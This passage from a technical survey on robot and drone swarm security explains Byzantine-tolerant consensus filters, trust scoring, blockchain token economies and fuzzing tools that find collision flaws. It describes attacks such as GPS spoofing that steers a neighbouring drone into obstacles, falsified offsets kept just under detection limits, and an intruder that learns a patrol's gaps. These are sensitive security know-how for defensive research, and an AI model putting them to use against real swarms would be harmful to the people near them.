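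To shorten such splits, Simionato and colleagues had robots temporarily increase their radio range from 10 to 50 cm after 45 seconds without a new block. In a swarm of 16 that waited for four blocks, the chance of consistent information rose from about 74% to 84%. More range may not help if an attacker is jamming the link. Other designs let each part of a split swarm add to a branching record and merge the branches later. *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022) uses such a record to let robots make decisions without constant contact. Simionato and colleagues objected that branching records can leave conflicts unresolved and fill up small robots' memory.

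### Trust based on behaviour

An identity check when a drone joins cannot detect a capture that happens later. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing members throughout a mission. A manager mixes real tasks with small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given place, and records how late and how accurately each drone arrives. It uses the results to update the probability that each drone is malicious.

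Suppose 20% of drones are malicious, and malicious drones arrive late in 60% of tests, while honest drones arrive late in 10%. After one late arrival, the probability that a drone is malicious rises to 60% (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08)). After two, it rises to 90%. The manager accepts drones with high trust, rejects those with low trust, and asks neighbours about the rest. The neighbours' scores give less weight to older good conduct and include an extra penalty for betrayal, so that a drone can't gain trust by behaving well and then use it to attack.

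The method relies on malicious drones performing worse because they save energy for later. A well-prepared attacker could complete every test, and an honest drone could fail several because of a worn motor or a headwind. Wang and colleagues simulated 500 drones, 20% of them malicious. They measured the overhead of their whole defence but not how many malicious drones the trust scores detected or how many honest ones they rejected.

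A bad score also has little effect if the attacker can return under a new name, as some of the attackers in the exploration study did. Behaviour scores therefore work best alongside certificates or physical checks that tie each score to one machine. If a genuine member is captured, the rest of the team has to reach agreement despite its false messages until its score falls far enough.

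## One lying robot: how a team can still agree

Drones that fly in formation need a common heading, and boats that search together need a common estimate of the current. Machines can reach such a shared value by exchanging values with their neighbours, a procedure engineers call *consensus*. The simplest version is repeated averaging, which one robot can ruin by sending false values.

### Repeated averaging

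At each step, every robot sends out its current value and then replaces it with a weighted average of its own value and those it has received:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = ∑ *w*ᵢⱼ × *x*ⱼ(*t*), summed over robot *i* itself and all its neighbours *j*

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is robot *j*'s value at step *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that robot *i* gives it. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A robot with *d* neighbours can give each value a weight of 1/(*d* + 1). When all the robots are honest and the links stay the same, the values converge if at least one robot's value can reach all the others, directly or through neighbours.

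Suppose that five robots all hear one another. Four are honest and start with the values 10, 12, 14 and 16, which average 13. The fifth reports 100 at every step, whatever it receives. The honest robots each average the five values and get (10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 100)/5 = 30.4. At the next step they reach 44.3. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100, so they are at about 99 after 20 steps, and the whole team eventually agrees on the liar's value.

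The attacker needs no skill for this, since a drone with a sensor stuck at 100 does the same damage as a captured one. Researchers call both Byzantine robots, after a 1982 thought experiment in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A robot that falls silent is easier to deal with, because the others can leave it out of the average once they notice.

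### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a filter called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). It requires each robot to know only its neighbours' values and a number *F*, the largest number of liars it expects among its neighbours. At each step, an honest robot does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
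2. It discards the *F* largest values above its own, or all of those above its own if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With *F* = 1 and equal weights, the first step of the example looks like this:

| Robot's value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
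| 12 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

At the next step, the robot with the lowest value moves from 13 to 13.75 while the others stay at 14, and the team converges on 14 without ever identifying the liar. The filter discards an honest value of 10 along with the false 100 because a robot cannot tell which extreme is the lie.

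An honest robot's new value always stays within the range of the honest robots' current values. Any received value above that range must come from a liar. A robot has at most *F* lying neighbours, so discarding the *F* highest values removes every value above the range, and discarding the *F* lowest removes every value below it. The remaining values are all within the honest range, and so is their average. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that this holds for any pattern of links.

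They also simulated a network of 14 members in which the best-connected one was malicious. With plain averaging, the malicious member pulled the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1 and prevented agreement. With the filter, the others stayed in that range and agreed.

### Why many links may still not be enough

Staying in the range does not guarantee agreement. Suppose that eight honest robots form two groups of four, one starting at 10 and the other at 20. Each robot hears all the others in its own group and two robots in the other group. If *F* = 2, every robot in the first group discards both 20s it hears, and every robot in the second discards both 10s, so no value ever changes.

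This network is well connected by the usual measure, since five robots would have to fail before the rest could split into separate parts. LeBlanc and colleagues noted that more elaborate algorithms can work despite *F* liars whenever that number of robots is at least 2*F* + 1, so five is enough for two liars. But those algorithms require the robots to know more about the network than who their own neighbours are, and they usually take more computing power.

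The filter depends on a different property, called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for every possible pair of non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least *r* neighbours outside its own group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), new information will then "penetrate at least one out of any two subsets". With *F* = 2, a robot needs at least three outside neighbours for an outside value to be certain to survive the filter, but the network of eight is only 2-robust, not 3-robust.

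One well-linked robot per group may not be enough, because that robot may be the liar. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property. A network is (*r*, *s*)-robust if at least one of these statements is true for any two groups that do not overlap:

- every robot in the first group has at least *r* neighbours outside that group
- every robot in the second group has at least *r* neighbours outside that group
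- the two groups together contain at least *s* robots with at least *r* neighbours outside their own group.

They then showed when the filter guarantees agreement in a fixed network, regardless of the starting values and what the liars send. The result in the last row extends one that Vaidya and colleagues had reached independently.

| Liars | Condition on the links |
|---|---|
| At most *F* in the whole team, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | The network must be (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust, and this is enough |
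| At most *F* among the neighbours of any honest robot, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | The network must be at least (*F* + 1)-robust, and (2*F* + 1)-robust is enough |
| At most *F* in the whole team, or among the neighbours of any honest robot, free to send different values to different neighbours | The network that remains without the liars must be (*F* + 1)-robust, and this is enough |

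In the second row, the necessary condition is weaker than the sufficient one. The filter works in some networks that meet only the necessary condition, but for every *F*, LeBlanc and colleagues constructed a 2*F*-robust network in which it fails. The difference between the second and third rows depends partly on the radios. A lying robot that uses an ordinary broadcast sends all its neighbours the same lie, but one with a separate link to each neighbour can send them different lies. The five robots in the first example meet all three conditions for *F* = 1.

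### The price of tolerating more liars

Tolerating more liars requires more links because the filter discards more honest values. For example, the members of a group may all hold lower values than the rest of the team. Each member discards the *F* highest values it receives, so it needs *F* + 1 neighbours outside the group for an outside value to survive. If *F* of these neighbours may be lying, it needs 2*F* + 1 to guarantee that an honest value survives.

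To meet the first condition in the table, every robot must hear at least 2*F* others. A team of 20 therefore needs at least 20 two-way links to tolerate one liar and at least 60 to tolerate three. A badly arranged network can fail even with more links than this. Even if all the robots hear one another, a team needs at least seven robots to tolerate three liars that send everyone the same value, and at least ten if the liars can send different values to different robots.

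*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the stronger condition as a trade-off for an algorithm that is practical to compute. This trade-off often suits small drones, since sorting a few numbers takes almost no processing power. Relays can perhaps replace some of the missing links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) adapts the filter to robots that pass on values from members several links away. This gives each robot more values to compare, but a lying robot along the route can alter the values it relays.

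Checking a network's robustness is much harder than running the filter. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method that works for every network, and a direct check has to cover every pair of groups, about 1.7 billion pairs for a team of 20. Building a robust network is easier than testing an existing one. A designer can start with a small, fully linked team that meets the first condition and preserve that condition by connecting each new robot to at least 2*F* + 1 existing members.

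### Keeping enough links while the robots move

Links between moving robots come and go. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that agreement is still certain if the network never goes more than some fixed number of steps without the required robustness. When they simulated a network that lost about half of its links in nine out of every ten steps, the honest members still agreed, but more slowly.

This helps with brief interruptions but not with a team that spreads out and stays apart. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) addresses that case by building robustness into the robots' motion control. A control barrier function is a mathematical constraint on movement that keeps a chosen quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, within a safe limit. Here the quantity represents robustness, so the robots can change neighbours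 as long as the network stays robust enough. The method is for teams in which followers must adopt a value set by leaders, which requires a stronger form of robustness than agreement among equals.

If every drone must stay within radio range of four others so that the team can tolerate two liars, the team can't search as large an area. An operator who values coverage more than protection may reasonably choose a smaller *F*.

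### Guessing the number of liars

The filter fails badly if *F* is too small. If a second robot in the example also reports 100 while *F* remains 1, each honest robot discards one 100 and averages in the other. After one step, the honest values are 30.4, 35.5, 35.5 and 35.5, and they eventually reach 100. An attacker who can invent team members can exceed the limit with a single captured drone, so the filter needs a reliable check on identities.

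If *F* is too large, the robots agree more slowly. With one liar and *F* = 2, the honest robots move from 10, 12, 14 and 16 to 12, 13, 14 and 15, a span of 3 units compared with 1 unit when *F* = 1. In a sparser network, they might never agree, like the two groups of four.

The owner can't work out the right value of *F* from the filter itself. For random faults, the owner can estimate it from maintenance records. If each of ten neighbours has an independent 1% chance of a bad sensor, the chance that more than one is bad is about 0.4%, so *F* = 1 is sensible. But if an attacker finds a flaw that all ten share, the number of liars may jump from none to ten.

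### Correcting false data on the links

An honest robot can appear to lie if an attacker alters its messages on the way to other robots, which is called false data injection. If the attacker alters the messages on only some links, the sender looks like a Byzantine robot that tells different neighbours different things. Digital signatures would let the receivers detect the change, unless the attacker alters the data before the sender signs it.

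In *Adaptive cooperative secure control of networked multiple unmanned systems under FDI attacks*, Zhang, Mei and Xu (2023) instead tried to estimate the false part of each message and subtract it. To save bandwidth, an encoder in each robot sends only a rounded figure for how much the robot's state has changed, and a decoder in the receiving robot adds up the changes. An attack on these messages is particularly harmful because the errors add up too. If an attacker adds 0.5 to every message, the decoded value is wrong by 10 after 20 messages.

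The decoder therefore also keeps a running estimate of the injected error:

decoded value = previous decoded value + received change − estimated false part

It adjusts this estimate at each step according to how far the robot still differs from its neighbours. A neural network learns the parts of the robot's own behaviour that the designers could not describe in advance. The controller uses both the estimate and the network to keep the robot on the common course.

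Zhang and colleagues proved that all signals in the system stay bounded, so the errors cannot grow without limit. They did not prove that the errors disappear, and a bounded error can still be large enough to cause a collision. The proof also assumes that the false signal is bounded. The tests were simulations, so it is unclear how well the decoder would distinguish an attack from a gust that had really pushed a neighbour off course.

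### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

Robots that share position data can check whether a message is physically plausible. Kargar Tasooji and Parasuraman (2025), in *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Cooperative Localization in Adversarial Environments*, studied robots that locate themselves without satellite positioning by measuring the distance and direction to one another. Each robot first predicts what a measurement should be from its last position estimate and the movements since. If the measurement differs from the prediction by more than a set limit, the robot discards it. Otherwise, the robot combines the measurement with the prediction according to how uncertain each is.

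Suppose a robot discards any measurement that differs from the distance it expects by more than a limit of 0.3 m. If it expects a teammate 1 m away and measures 1.6 m, it would discard the measurement. An attacker who knows the limit can stay under it by adding 0.2 m each time. Kargar Tasooji and Parasuraman found that the position error rose steadily as they raised the limit, because more of the attack went undetected. They also warned that too low a limit removes good measurements.

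They tested the method in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Seventeen robots followed a leader through a turn in a 3 m by 3 m area. An attacker falsified measurements in some zones and jammed the radio in others. The method gave smaller errors than two older methods, both with and without attacks. With 25 robots, the team's error settled below 0.25 m, according to the paper, but the error measure squares the distances, so the unit should be square metres.

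To save bandwidth, a robot in this design sends an update only when measurement and prediction differ enough. As the radius of the attack zones grew from 0.2 to 0.5, the average communication rate rose from 0.3 to 0.93, so the team used its radios most when the attacker was interfering with them most. According to the paper's explanation, well-connected teams should need a larger difference before they send anything, but its formula gives them a smaller one.

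The guarantee resembles the one by Zhang and colleagues. The position error stays bounded if the number of attacks per step is bounded and the designers know how noisy the sensors are. Kargar Tasooji and Parasuraman acknowledged that the second assumption may not hold outside the laboratory.

### Making false reports expensive

With these methods, a lying robot can keep sending false values indefinitely. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, made it pay in tokens for each one. Their robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of the tiles was white. The correct share was 25%, but the Byzantine robots usually reported 0%.

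All the robots kept copies of a shared blockchain record, which included a program with the rules of a small economy:

- Sending an estimate costs a robot 40 tokens.
- When the program has received as many estimates as there are robots, it compares them with the current shared estimate. It rejects those that are too far away and averages the rest to get the new shared estimate. In the first round it accepts everything.
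- Robots whose estimates the program accepts get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the others have lost.
- Each robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens when the blockchain reaches 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 blocks and so on, so the payments become rarer and rarer.

If the program rejects three of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots each gain about 9.2 tokens (120/13). A robot whose estimates are always rejected receives only its basic income. With a new block every 15 seconds, it would receive 12 payments in ten hours, enough for six estimates.

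Strobel and colleagues ran the system on up to 24 real palm-sized robots that could communicate over only 10 cm. Even with nine Byzantine robots among the 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average would have been wrong by about 9.4 points (25 × 9/24). Simulated Byzantine robots that reported random values did no more damage. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points.

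These tests are stronger than those in most work on Byzantine robots, although each setting had only five runs with real robots. The blockchain software used about a quarter of each robot's processor capacity, which is manageable. Delay is a greater limitation, as with the blockchain votes described earlier, so Strobel and colleagues suggested leaving urgent decisions to the robots themselves.

It is unclear how far a report could be from the shared estimate before the program rejected it. The 2023 manuscript gives the limit as 0.2, or 20 percentage points, but Zakir and colleagues, a later team that includes all three authors, give it as 0.1. The lower figure fits the results better. With nine liars among 24 robots, the first shared estimate would be about 0.16. A limit of 0.2 would then accept reports of zero indefinitely, while a limit of 0.1 would reject them and still accept honest reports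 of 0.25.

### Liars that stay within the limit

A more careful liar can read the shared estimate and report a slightly lower value. Strobel and colleagues expected this to do little harm as long as most robots are honest, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose that a quarter of the robots always report 0.09 less than the shared estimate *m*, and the rest report 0.25. The estimate settles where

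*m* = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (*m* − 0.09),

which gives *m* = 0.22, an error of 3 percentage points. To make the attack harder, Strobel and colleagues proposed that each robot first send a hash of its estimate and reveal the estimate only after enough hashes have arrived. A liar could then no longer adjust its report to those of the others in the same round, though it could still use the shared estimate from the round before.

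The calculation no longer holds if liars can keep joining. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues of a swarm open to newcomers, robots that reported 0.09 below the shared estimate pushed it towards zero. In another test, half of the initial eight robots were Byzantine and all the newcomers were honest. The shared estimate had already dropped so far that the newcomers' correct reports fell outside the limit that had protected it in the earlier experiments, so the program rejected them.

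Honest robots can also differ for good reasons. In the 2023 experiments, two honest robots sent poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run. The white tiles in those experiments were scattered at random, so every robot soon saw a fair sample. When Zakir and colleagues put the white tiles in two corners instead, twelve honest robots arrived at widely different estimates, depending on where they had driven. In the removal votes described earlier, the swarm therefore expelled some honest members along with the liars.

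Robots can report how much they have seen as well as what they found, so that the others can give less weight to a report based on a small sample instead of treating it as a lie. This is only a partial remedy, because a lying robot can also claim to have seen the whole floor.

### Agreement on a wrong value

The filter guarantees only that the agreed value lies between the lowest and highest honest starting values. In the example with five robots, the average of the honest values was 13 but the team agreed on 14. If the liar had always reported 0, the team would have agreed on 12. Even a normal-looking report of 16 would have moved the result to about 14.2. LeBlanc and colleagues warned that the liar in their simulated network might steer the others to any value in the honest range. This matters little if the honest readings are close together, but if they are headings ranging from 10° to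 90°, the liar could shift the agreed heading a long way.

The range of values reported by honest drones may also be wrong. If false satellite signals shift every drone's position by 500 m, the drones can agree on a meeting point 500 m from the intended one even if none of them lies. Neither the filter nor the token economy would catch this, because both detect only members that differ from the rest.

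Sometimes the robot that disagrees is the only one that is right. Suppose four robots in a warehouse measure 20, 21, 21 and 22°C, and a fifth finds a fire and measures 300°C. With *F* = 1, the others discard its value. The fifth robot follows the same rule, so it averages its own reading with three of the normal ones and lowers its value to 91°C. After more steps, it agrees with the others on about 21°C. Averaging suits quantities that should be the same for the whole team, such as a heading, but a robot that looks for fires or survivors should send its findings as separate alarms for a person or another robot to check.

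The weakness in all these cases is endogenous because it lies in the rule the robots use to combine their information. The harm is often only a poor estimate, which mainly affects the owner, but it becomes derivative when the agreed value controls movement near other people. When a single drone with a wrong heading leaves the formation, an operator may notice the gap. But if all the drones agree on the wrong heading, they stay in formation as they fly toward a crowd, and a display that shows only how well they agree will give no warning.

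## Testing swarm software for hidden flaws

A swarm can also fail because its software reacts badly to an unusual situation, even when no member sends false information and no machine breaks down. Two research tools search for such flaws by simulating large numbers of missions. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that disturbs a swarm with an extra drone, and *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) describes one that gives a single member a false position.

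Both tools are fuzzers, which run a program repeatedly with varied inputs until something goes wrong. Most fuzzers record which parts of the code each input runs and build new inputs from those that reach new parts. This works poorly for swarm software, which keeps repeating one loop of reading sensors, exchanging positions and computing a command. A few tests run most of the code but leave countless arrangements of the drones untried. Both tools therefore choose the next simulation another way.

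### How one drone's false position moves another drone

In many swarms, each drone works out its own velocity by adding several terms:

velocity = matching + goal + spacing + obstacle avoidance

The matching term keeps the drone at its neighbours' speed and direction, and the goal term moves it towards the destination. The spacing term pushes the drone away from neighbours that are too close and pulls it towards those too far away. The last term pushes the drone away from obstacles. Designers tune the terms so that they balance under normal conditions.

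Suppose drone A flies north at 5 m/s, 10 m to the west of drone B. B leads and does not adjust its course to A. A row of trees stands between them, 2 m east of A. False satellite signals then make B's receiver calculate a position 5 m too far east, and B sends this position to A.

| Term in A's rule | B's position is correct | B's position is false |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: 80% of B's velocity | 4 m/s north | 4 m/s north |
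| Goal: 1 m/s towards it | 1 m/s north | 1 m/s north |
| Spacing: 0.4 m/s for each metre above or below 10 m | 0 | 2 m/s east |
| Obstacles: 1 m/s away from anything closer than 2 m | 0 | 1 m/s west |
| Total | 5 m/s north | 5 m/s north and 1 m/s east |

As A moves east, the gap to B seems to shrink and the pull weakens. But at the trees the pull is still 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 m/s, more than the opposing push of 1 m/s. A hits the trees after about four seconds, although its own position was accurate throughout. If B's error had been 4 m, A would have stopped half a metre short of them. Uncorrected satellite positioning can produce an error of this size without any attacker.

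A fault that stays in one machine is easier to contain. If one of B's motors failed and B dropped out, A could continue without it. If B were flying alone with the same false position, it would be a few metres off its route, which rarely matters in open air. Yao and colleagues noted that most defences against false satellite signals ignore errors below 10 m because they look like normal inaccuracy. In a flock, however, B sends the error to other drones in a genuine message that would pass any signature check. The accident is also harder to investigate, because the log of the drone that crashed shows no positioning fault.

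Methods for reaching agreement when some robots send false information are little help against GPS spoofing. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) points out that every member receives the same false position, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Filters that discard extreme values are also unsuitable, because the drones' positions are supposed to differ.

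### How often the search found a collision

Yao and colleagues tested a flocking algorithm from 2018 that had already controlled 30 real drones. They simulated missions in which 5, 10 or 15 drones flew about 230 m to a destination, with one obstacle roughly halfway. No drone collided in the missions without false positions.

To choose which drone to deceive, the software builds a network that links each drone to the others that would move closer to the obstacle if that drone were given a false position. It ranks the drones by influence and pairs the most influential with those that pass closest to the obstacle. It then adjusts the timing of the false position step by step to bring the second drone in each pair closer to the obstacle.

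The table gives the share of missions in which this search found a collision, out of 100 missions for each combination.

| Error in one drone's position | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |

The average of 48.8% is not the chance that a real attack would succeed, because the software could repeat a mission up to 20 times for each pair of drones, while an attacker in the field cannot replay the flight. According to the abstract, the tool's success rate is ten times that of random fuzzing, but in the paper's comparison, with five drones and a 10 m error, the rates were 49% and 8%, about a sixfold difference.

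Larger swarms did worse mainly because at least one drone was more likely to pass close to the obstacle. A drone came within 4 m of it in 20% of the missions with five drones and in 98% of those with 15. In the five-drone missions where a drone passed within 3 m, even the smaller error always led to a collision. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by planning routes that stay farther from known obstacles, though these routes would be longer.

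The tool found no collisions in a second algorithm, so it would have wrongly reported those missions as resilient. For their 2026 paper, Yao and colleagues built a new search that compares each mission with and without the false position and looks for drones that pass an obstacle on a different side. If a drone does, a collision is likely somewhere between the two cases. This search found failures in 86.5% of missions with the second algorithm and 60.2% with the first. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the missions with the second algorithm had 14 obstacles instead of one.

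The second algorithm gives avoiding obstacles priority over keeping formation, but its drones collided with one another instead. In one case, a drone hemmed in by its neighbours stopped in front of an obstacle and was hit by another drone.

Yao and colleagues simulated the false signals in software and used no real drones. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* includes tests in two simulators and on Crazyflie drones. It reports that a single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide.

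### Flaws that an intruding drone exposes

SwarmFlawFinder tests a swarm by adding a drone that flies near the members and makes them swerve without touching them. It does not alter the swarm's data. A mission counts as failed if a member hits an obstacle or another member, or if the mission takes more than about twice its normal time.

The software checks whether a test has produced new behaviour by calculating how much each object influenced each drone. It repeats the simulation without that object and measures how far the drone's position changes. If removing the intruder moves the leader by 3 m and removing an obstacle moves it by 1 m, for example, the intruder accounts for 75% of the influence on the leader and the obstacle for 25%. The software then compares the record of these percentages with those from earlier missions. If the record is new, the next test differs only slightly from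 the current one; otherwise, it differs greatly.

Jung and colleagues tested four open-source algorithms for 24 hours each.

| Algorithm and task | Drones | Failed missions | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, flying in formation | 4 | 1,554 of 1,724 | 20 |
| SocraticSwarm, searching an area | 8 | 755 of 990 | 8 |
| Sciadro, searching for scattered targets | 10 | 287 of 811 | 6 |
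| Pietro's algorithm, search and rescue | 15 | 2,088 of 2,469 | 8 |

The researchers counted 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. But the 42 failures had only 15 root causes, which is a better measure of how much was wrong with the code.

Some of the causes were oversights. In Adaptive Swarm, the leader had no code for avoiding the other drones because the developers had assumed it would always fly ahead of them. When the intruder drove the leader back, the leader forced another member into a wall. The leader also measured the swarm's progress by the average position of its members. If one drone was stuck behind a wall while the others moved on, the average still advanced, so the leader did not wait. SocraticSwarm could assign a task to a drone that had already crashed and then wait for it indefinitely. Jung and colleagues reproduced several of the Adaptive Swarm failures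 with real drones in a laboratory.

These weaknesses are endogenous because they lie in the rules and settings the developers chose. Most of the harm falls on the owner, in wrecked drones and unfinished missions. The risk would become derivative if the obstacle were an occupied building.

Guided testing found more failures than random testing. With random tests, Jung and colleagues found 23 of the 42 failures in the same time. When they confined the random tests to the area SwarmFlawFinder had explored, they found 33. About half of the tool's advantage therefore came from finding the right area, and the rest from tests that depended on subtle timing.

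*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates how close a swarm is to breaking five rules, which cover distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress. It then moves an intruder drone to the position predicted to bring the swarm closest to breaking a rule. With four drones running Adaptive Swarm, 1,803 of 2,000 missions failed, compared with 1,521 using SwarmFlawFinder. A second version caused 1,947 failures, but its intruder could jump instantly from one place to another, which no real drone can do.

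The newer tool also found more distinct flaws in Adaptive Swarm, 24 compared with 20. But it missed all three flaws that stalled or slowed the swarm, because it steered the drones into crashes before they could run out of time. A developer who wants to find both kinds would have to give progress more weight in the score or use both tools.

### Repairs that replace crashes with delays

Jung and colleagues wrote repairs for the flaws and ran the tool again. The results for Adaptive Swarm show how one repair can make another problem worse. The table lists the number of failed missions in a day of testing. The comparison is rough because the total number of missions may have differed.

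| Repair | Crashes | Stalled or slow missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 708 | 846 |
| React to obstacles from twice as far away | 78 | 743 |
| Make the leader wait for stragglers | 711 | 793 |
| Detect and avoid obstacles more strongly | 126 | 453 |
| All six repairs together | 0 | 104 |
| All six, with smaller increases in distance and force | 0 | 0 |

Stronger avoidance prevented most crashes, but it nearly doubled the stalls in which the leader left a member behind, from 242 to 453. When Jung and colleagues combined all the repairs, the swarm easily got stuck because waiting for stragglers kept the drones together while stronger avoidance kept them away from obstacles. Halving the increases in distance and force solved this. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues enlarged the avoidance distance, the drones crashed less often but began avoiding obstacles too early, and some missions ran out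 of time.

One repair addresses the same imbalance as in the example with the trees. In Adaptive Swarm, the pull towards the other drones was so strong at long distances that a drone far from them could fly into a wall on the way. Jung and colleagues capped the pull and gave obstacles a much larger weight, which took six lines of code. This stopped those crashes, but the swarm often got stuck unless the leader was also made to wait.

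Single repairs added an average overhead of 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the algorithm, and all the repairs together added 2.2% to 11.4%. Jung and colleagues did not specify whether this was flight time or computing time. Either way, the overhead seems reasonable for preventing crashes. Much of the tuning was manual, but *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a University of Virginia thesis, uses the same measure of influence to find and correct bad settings automatically.

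Yao and colleagues did not test any fixes, but they suggested tuning swarms to account for sensor errors and, in the 2026 paper, checking a drone's satellite position against its other sensors. The check is more promising because it could stop the error before it reaches neighbouring drones, provided that the other sensors are accurate enough to detect a 5 m shift.

### An intruder that learns a patrol's habits

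A team can also have a weakness that causes no crash or delay. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) simulated robots guarding a building. An intruder succeeded if it could stay in one place for 30, 90 or 180 seconds without a robot passing. In each test, a small neural network started with no information about the patrol, observed it, and then chose when and where to enter.

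The tests covered three maps, teams of 1 to 12 robots, and four hand-written patrol strategies. On average, the learning intruder succeeded 91% of the time against one robot and 44% against 12. An intruder that chose its time and place at random succeeded 82% of the time against one robot and 25% against 12, so learning helped most against large teams.

Random patrols did worst here, although many designers use them so that an intruder cannot predict the robots' movements. The learning intruder beat them in 74% of tests, compared with 64% for the best strategy, in which the robots divided up the places to visit by auction. Robots that moved at random sometimes left large areas empty for a long time, and the intruder could recognise this without predicting any robot's next move. A patrol therefore has to cover the building well before unpredictability helps much.

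Ward and colleagues also used 25 20-minute recordings of three real robots patrolling an office at random. The results followed the same general pattern, but nobody tried to get in, and recorded robots cannot react to an intruder. The simulated intruder also knew every robot's position at all times, which a real intruder would struggle to do. Ward and colleagues accepted that their method cannot replace a full test in which people attack the whole security system, including its staff and computers.

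### What simulations leave out

The simulations by Yao and colleagues included no wind or other environmental noise, so the real failure rate could be higher or lower than the simulated one. A gust could push a drone into an obstacle without any attack, but it could also spoil an attacker's timing. Zhou and colleagues found that between 2% and 6% of simulated missions failed even with no intruder present.

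The result also depends on what the testers count as a failure. *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017) had already proposed a method that gradually evolves harder environments for a swarm. According to Jung and colleagues, this method counts a swarm splitting up as a failure, whereas Sciadro is designed to split its swarms to search faster. Pietro's algorithm has no code to prevent collisions between its drones. Jung and colleagues counted these collisions as failures, but Zhou and colleagues excluded them because the designer had not treated them as fatal.

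It is also unclear how well the tested algorithms represent swarms in commercial or military use. Jung and colleagues found 46 algorithms with published code, of which only 26 would run and only four suited their method. Two of those four later failed to run for Zhou and colleagues because they depended on outdated software. Companies generally keep their swarm software secret, so outsiders cannot test it this way.

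Few researchers fill these gaps with outdoor flights. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, found that 8% of 330 papers on swarms included an outdoor experiment and only 1% included one with more than three drones. Their method checks for collisions during the flight instead of searching for flaws beforehand. Each drone repeatedly calculates and broadcasts a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds. A drone takes avoiding action if another drone's box overlaps its own.

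They tested the method in 140 outdoor flights, including six with a swarm of eight, and the swarm avoided all collisions. The original program was too slow for the drones' small computers, and the radios were too unreliable for one central computer to do the checking. A simulation can easily omit these limits, but they shaped the design. Each check took about half a second, mostly to broadcast the box. A rushed calculation also makes the box too large. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after one millisecond of calculation but not after 50, so stopping at one millisecond would have caused a false alarm.

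A check in flight can prevent a collision that no tester foresaw, but it depends on accurate position data. Phillips and colleagues enlarged each box to allow for normal satellite error. If a false signal shifts a drone's measured position by more than that allowance, its box is in the wrong place and the other drones may miss a real conflict. The method also compares drones only with one another, so it would not have kept drone A out of the trees.

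## Teams that learn to cooperate, and how they are misled

Programmers wrote the flocking rules in the previous section by hand, so Jung and colleagues could repair one of them with six lines of code. Other teams learn to cooperate by trial and error, and their rules are spread over thousands of numbers in a neural network. No single number corresponds to a term such as spacing or obstacle avoidance. A tester can see such a team fail, but developers usually have to retrain it to fix the fault.

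### How a team learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the software that controls one machine) observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training gradually changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together for a shared reward, such as a point for every room the team has searched. The aim is to maximise

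*J* = average of (*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …)

where *r*ₜ is the team's reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a common method called Q-learning, each agent estimates the total reward, *Q*, that will follow each action it could take. After every step it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best *Q* at the next step − old *Q*)

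Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best estimate at the next step is 12, *γ* is 0.9 and the learning rate *α* is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so the old estimate rises to 10 + 0.1 × (12.8 − 10) = 10.28.

Agents trained this way come to rely on one another. Suppose two drones are trained to search a building with two wings, and drone B always takes the east wing. Drone A then earns the most reward by flying straight to the west wing, and gains nothing by checking on B. If B later breaks down, A has no learned response, because its estimates for that situation rest on little or no experience.

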